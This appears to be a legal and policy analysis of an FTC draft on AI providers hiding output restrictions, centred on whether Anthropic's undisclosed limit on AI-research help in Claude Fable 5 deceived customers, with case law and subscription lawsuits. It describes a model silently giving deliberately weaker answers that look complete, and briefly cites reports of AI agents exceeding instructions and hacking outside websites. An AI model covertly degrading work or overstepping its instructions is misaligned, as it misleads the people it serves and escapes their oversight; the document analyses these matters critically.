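There is also little evidence that hidden steering happens. According to Sayyed, the claim about "historical injustices" depends on a single Fox News article describing an Anthropic employee's remarks. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, and Sayyed thinks it should hold its own policy to a similar standard. He suggests that the FTC use Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand reports from companies, to find out what they promise, what consumers expect and whether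 the steering occurs. A better-documented case of secret interference, Anthropic's limit on AI research, had become public three weeks before the FTC released its draft, but the limit's stated purpose was unrelated to historical injustice.

### The figure of 90% who do not check

As its main evidence about consumer expectations, the FTC cites a *Forbes* article for the statement that consumers accept AI answers without further fact-checking over 90% of the time. According to Szóka and colleagues, the article drew on an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of users checked "facts and claims that matter" in their conversations with Claude. The *Forbes* headline was about the 91% who did not.

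Sayyed objects that the number, even if accurate, measures reliance, not what people believe about the developer's aims. Users may skip checking because they trust those aims, but they may also be busy, lazy or asking about something unimportant. If Anthropic counted only checks that appeared in the conversation, it also missed anyone who used a search engine in another window.

The figure does help the FTC's case on how much harm concealment could do, because people who rarely check answers are unlikely to notice a hidden restriction and more likely to act on the result. To show that concealment misleads users, the agency would still need a survey of what they expect.

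### Accuracy without a neutral baseline

The FTC assumes that a distorted answer can be measured against an undistorted one, but many requests have no undistorted answer. Sayyed gives the examples of advice about a marriage, a persuasive essay and a judgement on a disputed historical question, each of which has many defensible answers. In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) add that there is no "unaltered" output to serve as the standard. This is technically right, because the models people buy have been through post-training as well as pretraining, and post-training shapes their tone, caution and choice of emphasis.

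The FTC admits in footnote 37 that the line is hard to draw, but says a company crosses it by "forcing an AI system to prioritize a singular ideological objective over all else". Few developers would say they do this. The test would cover an extreme case but give little guidance about ordinary ones, such as a model trained to mention several sides of an abortion debate.

Sayyed proposes to limit the theory to things an outsider can verify, such as whether the system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. Most hidden restrictions could meet that test. The FTC can show that a system prompt favoured the bank that was paying without deciding which savings account is best. If the developer's records show that a safeguard made a chemistry answer vaguer, the FTC does not need to judge the answer against the whole of chemistry.

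The strength of the baseline objection depends largely on what the developer thinks of the altered answer. It is strong against the FTC's favourite example, a company that trains a model to discuss historical injustice. Such a company may sincerely believe it has improved the answers, as Szóka and colleagues point out, and the FTC would have to take a side to prove otherwise. The objection is fairly weak against silent degradation, the kind of restriction the FTC mentions least, because there is usually no such dispute when the developer set out to make the answer worse.

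### The exception for safety

Sayyed argues that footnote 40 does not follow from the deception test. A user whose request runs into an undisclosed safety limit does not get what she wanted, and neither does a user whose answer reflects an undisclosed commitment to equity. In both cases, the legal test is what a reasonable consumer would expect and whether a departure from that would matter to her. Sayyed thinks the FTC should require disclosure of both or of neither, unless it has evidence that consumers expect one and not the other.

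Such evidence may well exist. Chatbots have refused dangerous requests in public for years, and most users probably know this. That evidence would support an exception for refusals that users can see, but it would not show that people expect a chatbot to pretend to help. Someone who knows that her chatbot will not explain how to break into a computer may still assume that any security advice it gives is the best it can offer.

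The footnote may also be narrower than it first looks. American courts recognise only a few categories of unprotected speech, including true threats, fraud and speech integral to criminal conduct. A factual account of how a toxin works will often fall outside them, even though many developers restrict such material, so developers could not assume that the exemption covers everything they call safety. Neither category obviously covers a limit on AI research.

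Sayyed would rather broaden footnote 46 to make clear that safety training and refusals "consistent with disclosed policies" do not violate Section 5. That would protect developers that publish their restrictions but leave secret restrictions open to challenge. It is a better rule than the FTC's because it depends on what users have been told and does not require the agency to approve of the restriction.

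### Support for the proposal and calls to widen it

Many of the draft's critics agree with its starting point. Sayyed writes that people who rely on AI for important decisions "deserve to know" when a system pursues objectives materially different from those they expect. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial and legal guidance and for help with medical decisions (*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy*, 2026). ICLE, which wants substantial changes, supports the FTC's call for a national framework instead of differing state rules.

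Supporters can also reasonably argue against leaving the problem to the market, because competition works much less well when users cannot detect the fault. ICLE recalls that Google quickly changed its chatbot in 2024 after the public criticised its ideologically charged false outputs. Szóka and colleagues point out that users can put the same question to several services and compare the answers. Competition can work in these ways when the fault is visible on the screen.

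Applying the FTC's principle to every undisclosed objective, as Sayyed recommends, would widen the draft's scope considerably. A safety limit, a commercial arrangement and a political aim would all face the same questions about expectations and materiality. The FTC's text gives some support for this, since it declares motives irrelevant and mentions profit among them. Commercial steering would be the easiest place to start, because even Szóka and colleagues, who oppose the draft as a whole, accept that an AI service may deceive users if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest. Free Press (2026), a media policy group that also objects to the draft, distinguishes it from the FTC's earlier cases over deceptive claims about AI tools.

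### Can the FTC punish a developer's design choices?

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting most speech because of its content. Advertising gets less protection, and false or misleading advertising gets essentially none. The FTC can therefore act against a company that lies about its chatbot. It has much less power over the chatbot's opinions, and the draft comes close to regulating them.

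Critics rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis, but explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's speech in its main feeds. Texas wanted to correct a supposed bias against conservatives, but the Court said it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased".

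ICLE argues that AI developers exercise the same kind of editorial judgement when they choose training material and set policies for a model's answers. It also cites decisions about search engines. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), a federal court in New York rejected a claim against a Chinese search engine that allegedly hid pro-democracy material from its results. The court reasoned that a remedy would have interfered with the company's editorial choices.

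The Supreme Court has not decided how far this reasoning extends to AI. In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a platform necessarily makes a protected choice when it leaves content decisions to a language model. Sayyed thinks the answer will depend on the application, which seems the safer prediction. A model's account of a war looks much more like editorial expression than leaving a bug in someone's spreadsheet formula does.

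#### Advertising claims about content

Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC could not punish false advertising and leave an AI's design alone, because it "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". They give a good example from 2004, when activists asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the agency's chairman, declined because he saw no way to assess the slogan without assessing the news.

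But the FTC has sometimes challenged advertisements for books. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), a federal court in Maryland considered a publisher's advertising for a guide to treating diabetes. The court would not decide whether the guide's medical theories were sound, but it found that the FTC could challenge two statements in the advertising. The publisher had claimed that its programme had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it was about diet. It had also claimed that science had proved the programme could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although nobody had tested this.

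Hidden restrictions can fall on either side of this division. The FTC would struggle to enforce a promise of "unbiased" answers without ruling on political questions. But if a company promises that it never weakens answers or takes payment for recommendations, a court can compare the promise with the product's design, much as the Maryland court compared the diet claim with the contents of the guide. The developer could keep its restriction and stop making the claim.

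Szóka and colleagues also argue that the FTC cannot call motives irrelevant, because an economic motive is one of the requirements for speech to count as commercial. But they confuse the motive for advertising with the motive for steering answers. An advertisement for a paid chatbot is commercial because the company wants to sell subscriptions, and it remains commercial whatever the company's reason for steering the chatbot's answers, political or otherwise.

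#### One-sided examples and the 2026 ruling on viewpoint

The draft's political slant creates a separate problem. Its examples of wrongful steering involve equity, disparate impact and "left-wing ideology", while its exemptions cover safety and security. Sayyed warns that a court could infer the FTC is using deception law to supervise the opinions in AI outputs. Companies would also struggle to predict whether the agency would treat a given aim as ideological or protective.

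The Supreme Court made that risk more serious on 31 March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about a Colorado law that restricted what licensed counsellors could say in talk therapy. The Court held that Colorado was regulating speech based on viewpoint and that the lower courts had not examined the law strictly enough. According to Sayyed, the label a government puts on a law does not settle whether it regulates speech. But the Court listed fraud among the few traditional categories in which the government may regulate content more freely. The ruling leaves room for a case about a false product claim but makes it risky for the FTC to choose targets by their politics.

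### Can the FTC require disclosure?

The draft offers disclosure as a way to avoid liability, but the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. The leading case on advertising is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. It allowed such requirements for "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, so long as they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

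In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the same lenient standard to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post a notice about free or low-cost services the state offered, including abortion. The notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and abortion was a controversial subject.

The facts of *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) are closer to AI. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on politically disputed terms. The judges suggested a milder requirement, under which companies would say whether they moderated certain categories of speech without having to define them.

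Szóka and colleagues think the FTC's proposed disclosure would fail under these rules because political bias in AI is now a controversial subject and a company would have to tell users that its system does not give "the best answer possible", a judgement the company may reject. Sayyed believes the FTC could avoid the problem by promising to accept an accurate, factual description in the company's own words, and that the problem would arise only if the agency insisted on its own characterisation, for example by making a company call its design choices ideological.

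Most hidden restrictions are not hard to describe factually. Notices such as "This service gives limited help with military drones", "A different model wrote this answer" and "A bank paid to appear here" give users information about the product without taking a side in a political argument. They resemble the court costs disclosure in *Zauderer* much more than the abortion notice in *NIFLA*. The reasoning in *X Corp.* also favours naming only the restricted category, which suits a developer that wants to keep its mechanism secret. A requirement to define "dangerous" research or "extremist" content publicly would be harder to defend.

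Requiring disclosure is also easier to justify when it corrects something the company has said. The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, so the FTC could forbid the false claim, and letting the company add a clear qualification is the milder remedy. A general duty to disclose restrictions would need a stronger justification, because it would also bind companies that had misled nobody.

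### Since the comment period closed

There is no public sign that the FTC has revised the proposal or brought a case based on it since 31 July. Companies may still take notice of it. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether their public statements on accuracy match the objectives their models are designed to optimise.

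The agency has meanwhile opened a much broader investigation. On 30 September a senior official told reporters that the FTC was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories over possible dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports the news alongside recent disclosures that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. The inquiry began in the summer and concerns unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which draws on other outlets' reports. The FTC has not said which conduct it is examining.

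None of these reports connects the investigation with the July proposal, and the investigation may have nothing to do with hidden restrictions. It could still produce some of the evidence the draft lacks, because the FTC can formally demand information from the companies. Their internal instructions, test results and customer research would show far better than slogans what they promised and whether they secretly did something else.

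## Was the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 deceptive under US law?

No court or regulator has ruled on the limit Anthropic placed on AI research in Fable 5, and no public complaint appears to be about it. The nearest official action is the FTC's investigation of AI companies. On 14 October 2026, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the demands cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Documents on safeguards and marketing would also be relevant to an inquiry into the hidden limit, but nothing public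 connects the FTC's investigation to it.

Customers have sued Anthropic over what their subscriptions delivered, but on grounds other than the hidden limit. One complaint concerns advertised usage allowances, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. Another concerns weaker performance in Claude Code, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026).

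Any answer is a prediction from older cases, and lawyers could reasonably disagree with it. The FTC would probably have a fairly good case that Anthropic's launch post misled some developers, but a much weaker case that the limit was unfair.

### What the launch post led readers to believe

The FTC would start with three statements in the launch post, which was marketing as well as news because it gave Fable 5's prices and availability.

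Anthropic promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." The promise was literally true, because "this" referred to sending a request to Opus 4.8, which the hidden limit never did. But the FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it gives, and a reader could easily have understood this one to mean that Anthropic would tell users whenever it restricted an answer.

The sentence that introduced the list is more damaging. In it, Anthropic said it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn". It then covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and a new policy on keeping customer data, but left out the limit on AI research, which it described as new in the system card it published the same day. Without that introduction, Anthropic could have said it never claimed the list was complete.

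The post also claimed that Fable 5's performance was "effectively the same" as Mythos 5's in sessions with no fallback. A developer whose request triggered the hidden limit saw no fallback, so the claim covered her session. Unless Mythos 5 carried the same limit, the claim was untrue for her. Anthropic would reply that it was describing performance in general, and that weakening the model on 0.03% of traffic would barely change an average. That reading of "effectively" is reasonable but less persuasive for a customer whose work fell mostly within the restricted area.

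Other evidence suggests that people understood the restrictions to be visible. Goldman reports that on launch day Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune that the company would at first block some harmless requests. The next day, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* (Tarre, 2026) listed the same sensitive areas as the post. One trade journalist's account can't replace a consumer survey, but he was probably reading more closely than most customers.

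Anthropic's best answer is that the post also referred readers to the system card for its "wider suite of safeguards". A careful reader might have inferred that there was more to know. But Anthropic had just said that it would cover every new safeguard, so most readers would have assumed that the wider suite meant the older ones.

The post was probably a half-truth. This conclusion does not depend on the FTC's disputed theory that the whole AI industry has implicitly promised its best output. Sayyed rejects that theory but accepts that ordinary deception law applies when a company makes an express, provably false claim about its AI system.

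### Did page 13 correct the impression?

Anthropic published the policy in plain terms. The passage was on page 13 of the system card, and the current version lists that section in its table of contents as "Novel safeguards". A reader on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quoted the passage within an hour of someone posting the card there. A company that wanted to deceive its customers would hardly have written that the limit would "not be visible to the user".

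But the rest of the card did little to help a reader find the limit. In the summary on page 3, Anthropic describes the extra safeguards as blocking tasks "in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity". On page 12 it again mentions only those two fields. The changelog records no revision to either sentence, so a developer who read only the summary on launch day would have got much the same impression as from the post. Even the passage on page 13 softened the message. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* records that, after explaining how it would make the model less effective, Anthropic added, "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests".

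#### Professional developers

The FTC would ask what a reasonable developer would do, since Anthropic sold Fable 5 to developers as well as to the public. Developers read technical documents, and some read system cards. A laboratory that trains large models would have had good reason to check the Fable 5 system card. If its staff read page 13, they knew about the limit and Anthropic did not deceive them, although they still could not tell which answers the limit had affected.

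Most developers probably do not read system cards before trying a new model. A system card is a safety report, and someone who wants to know how a product behaves is more likely to look at the API documentation. Anthropic now explains its restrictions there and on its help pages, which suggests it could have done so in June.

Anthropic could also point out that news of the limit spread within hours. That would mean the post misled fewer people, but critics spread the news, and the FTC asks whether the seller's own statements were likely to mislead. The FTC has also accepted small print mainly where it adds a minor qualification, but the passage on page 13 contradicted the impression that Anthropic had listed every new safeguard and would tell users when one applied.

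The card is a defence against claims by developers, but probably not a complete one. It would work best against a large AI laboratory and worst against a small team that chose Fable 5 because of the announcement.

#### Ordinary subscribers

The card would not correct the impression for someone who uses Claude to write letters or plan a holiday, because no reasonable person reads 319 pages of safety tests before doing that. But such a user was also very unlikely to encounter a limit on AI research.

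This creates a difficulty for the FTC, because the ordinary subscribers who were most likely to miss page 13 had the least reason to care about it. The big laboratories had the most reason to care, but they were also the most likely to read it. The agency's best witnesses would fall between these groups, perhaps a university team that designs chips for machine learning, or four people at a start-up writing code to train a model across many machines. The FTC could treat them as consumers even though they used Claude for work, as it did with the schools that bought Evolv's scanners and the farmers who bought International Harvester's tractors.

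### Did the limit matter to customers?

Anthropic could argue that a limit on 0.03% of traffic is not material. Sayyed thinks the FTC's caution over implied claims is particularly important when a distortion affects only some of a system's outputs.

Given the small share, knowing about the limit would probably not have changed what the average subscriber bought or how she used it. But the start-up might pay for Fable 5 mainly to get code for training its model. Anthropic expected the limit to affect mainly a few organisations. Because its launch post addressed developers directly, the FTC could judge materiality from their point of view.

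The agency might not need to prove materiality, because express claims are presumed material, and the claims about performance and about covering each new safeguard were express. Anthropic could try to rebut that presumption with evidence that customers did not care about the claims.

The reaction in June would make that difficult. Researchers who learned of the limit said it changed their view of the product, and the friends consulted for *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* became reluctant to use it. Even critics who objected to the restriction and not to the secrecy would help the FTC, because a restriction is material to people who dislike it enough to avoid the product. But these critics were unusually well informed and vocal, and a court would also want evidence from ordinary customers.

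The doubt that the limit raised about other answers is harder to use as evidence of deception. Someone who worries that Fable 5 may be holding back already knows about the limit, so she is no longer deceived about it. Her worry shows that the information was material, because it changed how she used the model, but not that Anthropic misled her about answers the limit did not affect.

Anthropic might also argue that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, so nobody could reasonably expect good help with that work. This argument is fairly persuasive against a direct competitor that knowingly broke the terms, but much less so against the university team, whose work a classifier might mistake for a competitor's.

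### If the launch post had made no promises

Alternatively, the FTC could argue that the weakened answers were misleading in themselves. They looked complete, as did the abridged books the agency once challenged. According to Goldman, the critics felt that the limit undermined a basic expectation that a tool will either do what a user asks or tell her that it won't. If a survey showed that most users share this expectation, the FTC would not need to rely on the launch post.

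Without such a survey, this argument is weaker than the one based on the post. Anthropic would say that Fable 5 worked normally for almost everyone and was reasonably fit for use, the standard Ohlhausen applied to Lenovo's laptops. The FTC could answer that fitness depends on the task, and that deliberately degraded training code is not fit for training anything. Neither argument has clear support in the older cases, which involved products that were the same for every buyer.

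### The safety motive

Anthropic's wish to avoid speeding up developers whose safeguards are weaker would not be a defence to a deception claim, because a company can pursue a good purpose and still describe its product accurately.

The limit's purpose counts as a benefit under the unfairness test. If the limit slowed the spread of dangerous AI systems, consumers would benefit like everyone else, though Anthropic said it was unsure how severe the risk was. Anthropic could not easily claim a benefit to competition, since the limit was meant to make its product less useful to rivals.

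The FTC would also want to know what hiding the limit added. Anthropic said secrecy allowed an earlier launch and fewer false positives, both of which benefit customers. But the company announced a visible replacement the next day, and it was already notifying users about blocked requests on cybersecurity, where an attacker has at least as much to gain from probing the filter. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if silence resists tampering better, Anthropic did not use it for more dangerous categories like cybersecurity, and the FTC would probably ask the same.

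The unfairness case would more likely fail on injury. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for all users three days after launch and did not restore access until 1 July, so the hidden version had little time to do harm. Nobody has publicly identified a project that the hidden limit damaged, though losses are easy to imagine. At the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged businesses, a start-up that generated 20 million tokens of weakened code would have paid $1,000 for it, and might have lost far more in engineers' time. The FTC would need evidence that such losses occurred, or were likely to occur, on a substantial scale.

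The short duration would also make the FTC less likely to bring a deception case, although the agency would not have to prove injury. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court to stop an unlawful practice (Fair, *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement*, 2023), but Anthropic had already agreed to stop this one. An agency with limited staff might reasonably prefer a case with a longer history and more victims.

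### Would the FTC's exceptions protect a limit on AI research?

The FTC's July draft would make the deception case easier if the agency adopted it, because the draft condemns deliberately weakening an answer for another purpose. Anthropic would then look to the exceptions in footnote 40, which cover cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce unprotected speech.

Neither exception fits well. Code for training a language model is not fraud, a threat or any other recognised kind of unprotected speech, and Fable 5 did not refuse to write it. Anthropic could argue that the limit served cybersecurity, because a rival's powerful model might help hackers. But in the system card it presented cybersecurity as a separate area with its own visible safeguard, and it justified the research limit by the pace of AI development. If the exception covered every measure that might indirectly reduce hacking,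 it would cover almost any restriction on a competitor.

The footnote on hallucinations would not help Anthropic either, because the weakness was part of the design. Sayyed's suggested exception, for safety training and refusals that follow "disclosed policies", comes closer. Anthropic would say that the paragraph on page 13 of the system card was disclosure. The FTC would answer that a disclosure has to be one customers are likely to see, and that a deliberately worse answer is not a refusal.

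### How the result changes with the facts

The table compares the original limit with five variations. Each variation changes one feature and keeps Anthropic's other statements the same as far as possible.

| Facts | Deceptive? | Unfair? | Confidence in the answer on deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit as launched | Probably, for developers who relied on the launch post; doubtful for ordinary subscribers | Probably not | Moderate |
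| Visible refusal under an unpublished policy | Probably not, though the incomplete list would still carry some risk | Very unlikely | Moderate |
| Silent routing to a weaker model on a plan sold by model name | Yes | Possibly, if it continued and many customers paid for the better model | High |
| Hidden political steering | Unclear, unless the company had made a specific claim of neutrality | Unlikely | Low |
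| Prominent policy-level notice, no instance-level notice | Probably not | Possibly, for harmless requests that the safeguard weakened by mistake | Fairly high |
| Restriction disclosed nowhere | Yes, given the launch post | More likely than for the limit as launched | High |

A visible refusal would remove most of the harm. The start-up would learn on its first attempt that Fable 5 would not write the training code, and could use another tool. Anthropic would also have kept the promise that readers probably inferred from the post, that they would know when Fable 5 was restricting them. But Anthropic's claim to cover every new safeguard would still be a problem. A customer who paid for Fable 5 to write training code could say that the claim induced her to buy, and learning the truth later would not undo that. If the company had never published a list, her case would be close to a pure omission.

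*Silent routing* is the clearest case because the product's name would be false. Businesses select Fable 5 by name and pay its price, so an answer from Opus 4.8 under that name would not be what they ordered. It would also contradict, almost word for word, Anthropic's promise to tell users when a request went to Opus 4.8. Silent routing, which some news reports wrongly attributed to Anthropic, would therefore have been easier to prove unlawful than what the company did.

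*Hidden political steering* might mean secretly instructing Fable 5 to favour the AI laws that Anthropic supports. The instruction would matter to many users, but the FTC would face a serious First Amendment defence. Fentonmiller relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court gave video games full constitutional protection even though they are interactive software sold for profit. Chatbot answers about politics could receive similar protection. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could point to a factual claim. For example, Anthropic's system card includes a section on tests of political even-handedness. If a company published such results and then secretly instructed the model it sold to take a side, the agency could compare the tested model with the one customers received, without having to decide which political answer was right.

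A *prominent policy-level notice* would probably have prevented the deception. Anthropic could have added a fourth item to its list, stating that Fable 5 gives weaker help with building frontier models without notifying the user. A developer who read this would have known not to rely on Fable 5 for that work. The notice would have to stay where new customers would see it, since a launch post soon disappears from view. The notice would be less useful to someone in a neighbouring field who reasonably believed that the limit did not apply to her. If the classifier weakened her answers by mistake, she would have no way to find out, and her complaint would fit unfairness better than deception.

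If Anthropic had not disclosed the restriction anywhere, it would have lost its main defence, the disclosure on page 13. The launch post would still have contained the same claims, and the secrecy would have looked deliberate. The FTC would also have had much more trouble discovering the restriction, and would probably have needed internal records or an employee willing to talk.

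## Who can sue, and what have courts said about AI subscriptions?

A user who believes an AI company secretly weakened the answers it gives her can complain to the FTC, but she cannot sue the company under Section 5. Only the agency can enforce that provision, as a federal appeals court held in *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973). Her own case must rest on a state consumer statute, a contract or an older legal claim such as misrepresentation.

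### What the FTC can obtain

The FTC can seek an order that makes a company stop a deceptive practice. A company that violates an FTC order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Getting money back for customers is harder. For decades the FTC asked federal courts for refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section allows only injunctions. As a result, the agency lost a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender.

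The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the Act when a company breaks one of the agency's consumer protection rules. If no rule was broken, it must win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". That would be hard to show for a safeguard the developer described in its own system card. Companies sometimes agree to pay anyway, as DoNotPay did in 2024.

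The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act may offer a quicker route. It requires a company that sells a self-renewing subscription online to clearly disclose all material terms before it takes the customer's billing details. If the company does not, the FTC can seek refunds and penalties. In 2021 the agency applied the statute to MoviePass, which had sold subscribers a cinema ticket a day. The FTC alleged that MoviePass locked out some of its heaviest users by cancelling their passwords and blaming suspected fraud. MoviePass settled, so no court decided whether a secret limit on a service is a "material term" of the subscription. If it is, the same theory could cover most paid chatbots.

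### State attorneys general

*AMG* does not bind the states. Many attorneys general can seek both refunds and penalties, and California's can ask for up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law. They can also demand documents before they sue, which is useful when the only proof of a restriction is in the company's records.

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about alleged political bias. Someone had asked several chatbots to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, and some had put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers, and asked for internal records on whether they had deliberately shaped such answers.

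Missouri's Merchandising Practices Act bans the "concealment, suppression, or omission of any material fact" in a sale or advertisement. As written, this covers some silence that the FTC would excuse as a pure omission. Bailey's request for records was a poor test of the Act because it concerned a ranking of presidents, which is an opinion. A much better target would be a chatbot suspected of favouring a bank that pays its developer.

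### California's consumer statutes

Private plaintiffs often sue AI companies in California, where many of the companies are based. The state's Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) bans a list of deceptive practices and lets consumers claim damages. The False Advertising Law (FAL) covers misleading advertisements, and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs suing under the FAL or the UCL must personally have lost money or property, and they can obtain only an injunction and the return of money.

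The California Supreme Court interpreted that last requirement generously in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011). Buyers of locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A." could sue even though the locks worked, because they said they would not have bought the locks without the label. An AI subscriber could argue that she would have paid less, or nothing, had she known about a restriction. In federal court, however, she may lose her claim for a refund under the UCL or the FAL if ordinary damages would adequately compensate her, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020).

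### Kahn v. Anthropic

On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of a proposed class action over Anthropic's Claude Max subscriptions go forward. According to his *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, Anthropic sold a $100 monthly plan as giving "5x more usage than Pro" and a $200 plan as giving "20x more usage than Pro". Pro cost $17 to $20. The multiples were accurate for each five-hour session, but subscribers also had weekly limits, which did not rise in proportion. The plaintiffs, Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith, calculated that for one model, Sonnet 4, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage and the $200 plan gave six times.

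On those figures, a customer on the $200 plan paid at least ten times Pro's price for six times its weekly usage. She could also use up her weekly allowance in fewer full sessions than a Pro customer. If her session allowance was 20 times Pro's and her weekly allowance only six times Pro's, she could run out after 30% as many. Kahn alleged that one full session took 15% of his weekly allowance, so seven would exhaust it.

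Tse asked whether a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a judge can rarely answer no this early in a case, and only if the advertisement itself makes deception impossible to prove. Tse reasoned that people who pay by the month could plausibly take "20x more usage" to mean 20 times more per month.

#### The asterisk

Anthropic answered that its plans clearly offered extra usage per session, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). On one of its main sales pages, an asterisk after "more usage" led to a note stating only that usage limits applied, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) explains. A customer who read the note could still have believed that her limit was 20 times as high as Pro's. The explanation that the multiples applied per session was "two hyperlinks away from the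 primary sales pages", according to the ruling, as quoted in Constantin's *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (2026).

This part of the ruling matters most for hidden restrictions. If disclosure on a help page two clicks away is not enough to end a case at the outset, disclosure on page 13 of a system card probably isn't either.

#### Services and consumers

The CLRA applies only to goods and services, and Anthropic argued that a Claude subscription is neither. Tse rejected the argument, which had some support in *Fairbanks v. Superior Court* (2009), where the California Supreme Court held that life insurance falls outside the statute. But the CLRA defines services to include work and labour. An insurer mainly promises to pay money if something happens, while a chatbot company does continuing work for its subscribers by running the model on its own computers whenever they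 send a request.

The CLRA also protects only people who buy for personal, family or household purposes. Anthropic won on this point against Kahn because he had not given enough detail to show that his use was personal rather than commercial. Quartz (2026) reported that he started with casual personal use and later moved to heavy coding work. Smith's claim under the same statute survived.

#### What remains of the case

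The claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract also go ahead. Tse dismissed the UCL and FAL claims, as well as Kahn's CLRA claim, and gave the plaintiffs until 2 December to amend. Constantin adds that Tse rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods. Anyone who sues because a company changed a model partway through a monthly subscription may face the same result.

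Tse had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, so he decided only that their claim is plausible. The case concerns how much subscribers could use Claude, not how well it answered. A court can compare "20x" with a usage limit far more easily than "our most capable model" with a vague paragraph. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic replaced the $200 plan in November with Ultra, which it advertises as giving ten times Pro's weekly capacity. The new plan shows that the company could state a weekly multiple clearly, but it does not prove that the old wording was deceptive.

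### Lawsuits over reduced or weaker service

In June 2026 two users of Perplexity, an AI search and research service, brought a proposed class action against the company. According to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, they allege that it drew customers into fixed-term contracts and then "dramatically" cut what they could use partway through the term, without notice.

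These are only allegations, but they resemble the FTC's complaint that AT&T slowed data speeds for customers who were still under contract. The suit differs from one over silent degradation because users can usually tell when a function is gone or they have run out of searches.

The class action over weaker performance in Claude Code comes closer to silent degradation, because those customers complain about the quality of the tool's work. They might win on the tool's lower default effort alone if Anthropic did not give adequate notice of it. To prove silent degradation, they would need evidence that Anthropic decided to degrade the tool secretly, which it says it never did.

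Silent routing would be easier to prove than either, if someone discovered it, because the plaintiff could compare the model named on her invoice with the company's record of which model answered.

### When California law requires a seller to speak

If an AI company promised nothing specific, a subscriber has to show that the company had a duty to tell her about the restriction. California courts usually start with a list from *LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997). Outside relationships of special trust, such as between a lawyer and a client, a party must disclose a material fact if it alone knows the fact, actively conceals it, or has made a partial statement that misleads without it.

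*Partial statements* are California's version of the half-truth, so an incomplete list of restrictions could qualify.

A plaintiff has a good argument for *exclusive knowledge* when a restriction is hidden, because the developer knows what its safeguards do and a customer normally cannot find out. The argument is weaker if the developer has published the restriction, even in a long document. The plaintiff would reply that the developer still knew far more than she could reasonably have discovered, and some courts accept superior knowledge as enough.

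*Active concealment* requires more than silence. A developer that designs a weakened answer to look like a normal one has arguably taken a step to hide the weakening. The case is clearer if the developer lies when a customer asks about it, or gives her a false reason for a refusal.

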